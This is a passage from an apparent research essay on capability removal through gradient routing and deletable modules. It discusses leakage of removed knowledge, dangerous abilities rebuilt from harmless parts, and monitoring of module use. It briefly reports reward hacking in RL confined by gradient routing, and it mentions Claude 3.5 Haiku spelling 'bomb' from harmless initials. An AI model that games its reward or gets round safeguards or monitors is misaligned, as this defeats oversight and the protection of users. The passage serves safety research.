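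Shilov and colleagues measured leakage directly in models trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with parts reserved for Spanish. When a fifth of the Spanish text was unlabelled, the network left after removing those parts had learned as much from the 144 million unlabelled tokens as an ordinary model would from 965,000, a leakage of 0.7%. Leakage stayed at or below 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it was lower in larger models, although the largest had only 64 million parameters. Spanish is probably easier to isolate than virology, because it shares far fewer words with English than virology does with medicine.

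GRAM is designed to allow some leakage. In Roland and colleagues' experiments with children's stories, the compute ratio was 0.88 on kept topics and 0.69 on removed ones when the special topics never updated the core, and 1.04 and 0.89 when they always did. Sharing makes the model better at a subject, but it also leaves more of that subject in the model after the module is removed.

Reinforcement learning after the initial training could also move a skill out of its module. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) gives some evidence that localisation can work during this stage. In small test environments, it used gradient routing to confine reward hacking to removable parts, and the deployed configuration did not hack at all. Penalising the hacking failed to eliminate it in five of the environments. But reward hacking is a disposition, which may be easier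 to confine than a body of knowledge. Watts and Sokol propose testing this more directly by penalising a model for using a module and checking whether the skill disappears or moves elsewhere.

Leakage also limits what deleting a module can prove. If a model gets worse at virology without its virology module, the module contributed to that ability, but the rest of the network may still have enough of it to be dangerous. To check this, a developer would need to retrain the reduced model and compare its recovery with that of a model that never saw the virology texts. GRAM and selective gradient masking did well on such comparisons, but these measured how well the models predicted text. Shilov and colleagues' models were too small for tests of dangerous capabilities to give meaningful results, and Roland and colleagues did not run such tests.

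### When harmless parts are enough

Even if nothing leaks, a model might still work out how to make a chemical weapon from general chemistry and planning, which is the other problem Watts and Sokol raise. Claude 3.5 Haiku similarly spelled "bomb" from the initials of harmless words. No module would be labeled with that ability, and a developer could not delete chemistry and planning without ruining the model.

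Some experiments show how closely such subjects overlap. The Wikipedia model lost 38% of its training in medicine, chemistry and environmental subjects when biology was removed. When Jin and colleagues removed hazardous biology, ten biology and health subjects accounted for 57–75% of the fall in the MMLU score, although they make up only 15% of its questions. These results show that removal damages knowledge of related subjects, but not whether the remaining knowledge is enough to rebuild the dangerous ability. GRAM's success with several modules switched on doesn't show this either, because Roland and colleagues tested each subject separately, not on tasks that need several at once.

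Watts and Sokol reply that it would be easier for a model trained with a chemical weapons module to use that module than to become competent without it. This is plausible when a monitor is watching a module that is still present. It doesn't apply once a developer has deleted the module, because the model can then use only the harmless parts.

A user or the model itself can also supply the missing knowledge. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to offer little protection against someone who puts the dangerous information in the prompt, a weakness it shares with filtering. An AI agent with internet access could look up virology, and Watts and Sokol would rely on monitoring its searches to catch this.

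Researchers could test for composition safely by removing the virology module from a large model and giving the model a harmless laboratory problem that requires virology, chemistry and planning. They could run the test with and without reference books, then compare the results with those of a filtered model and of the same model with the module switched on.
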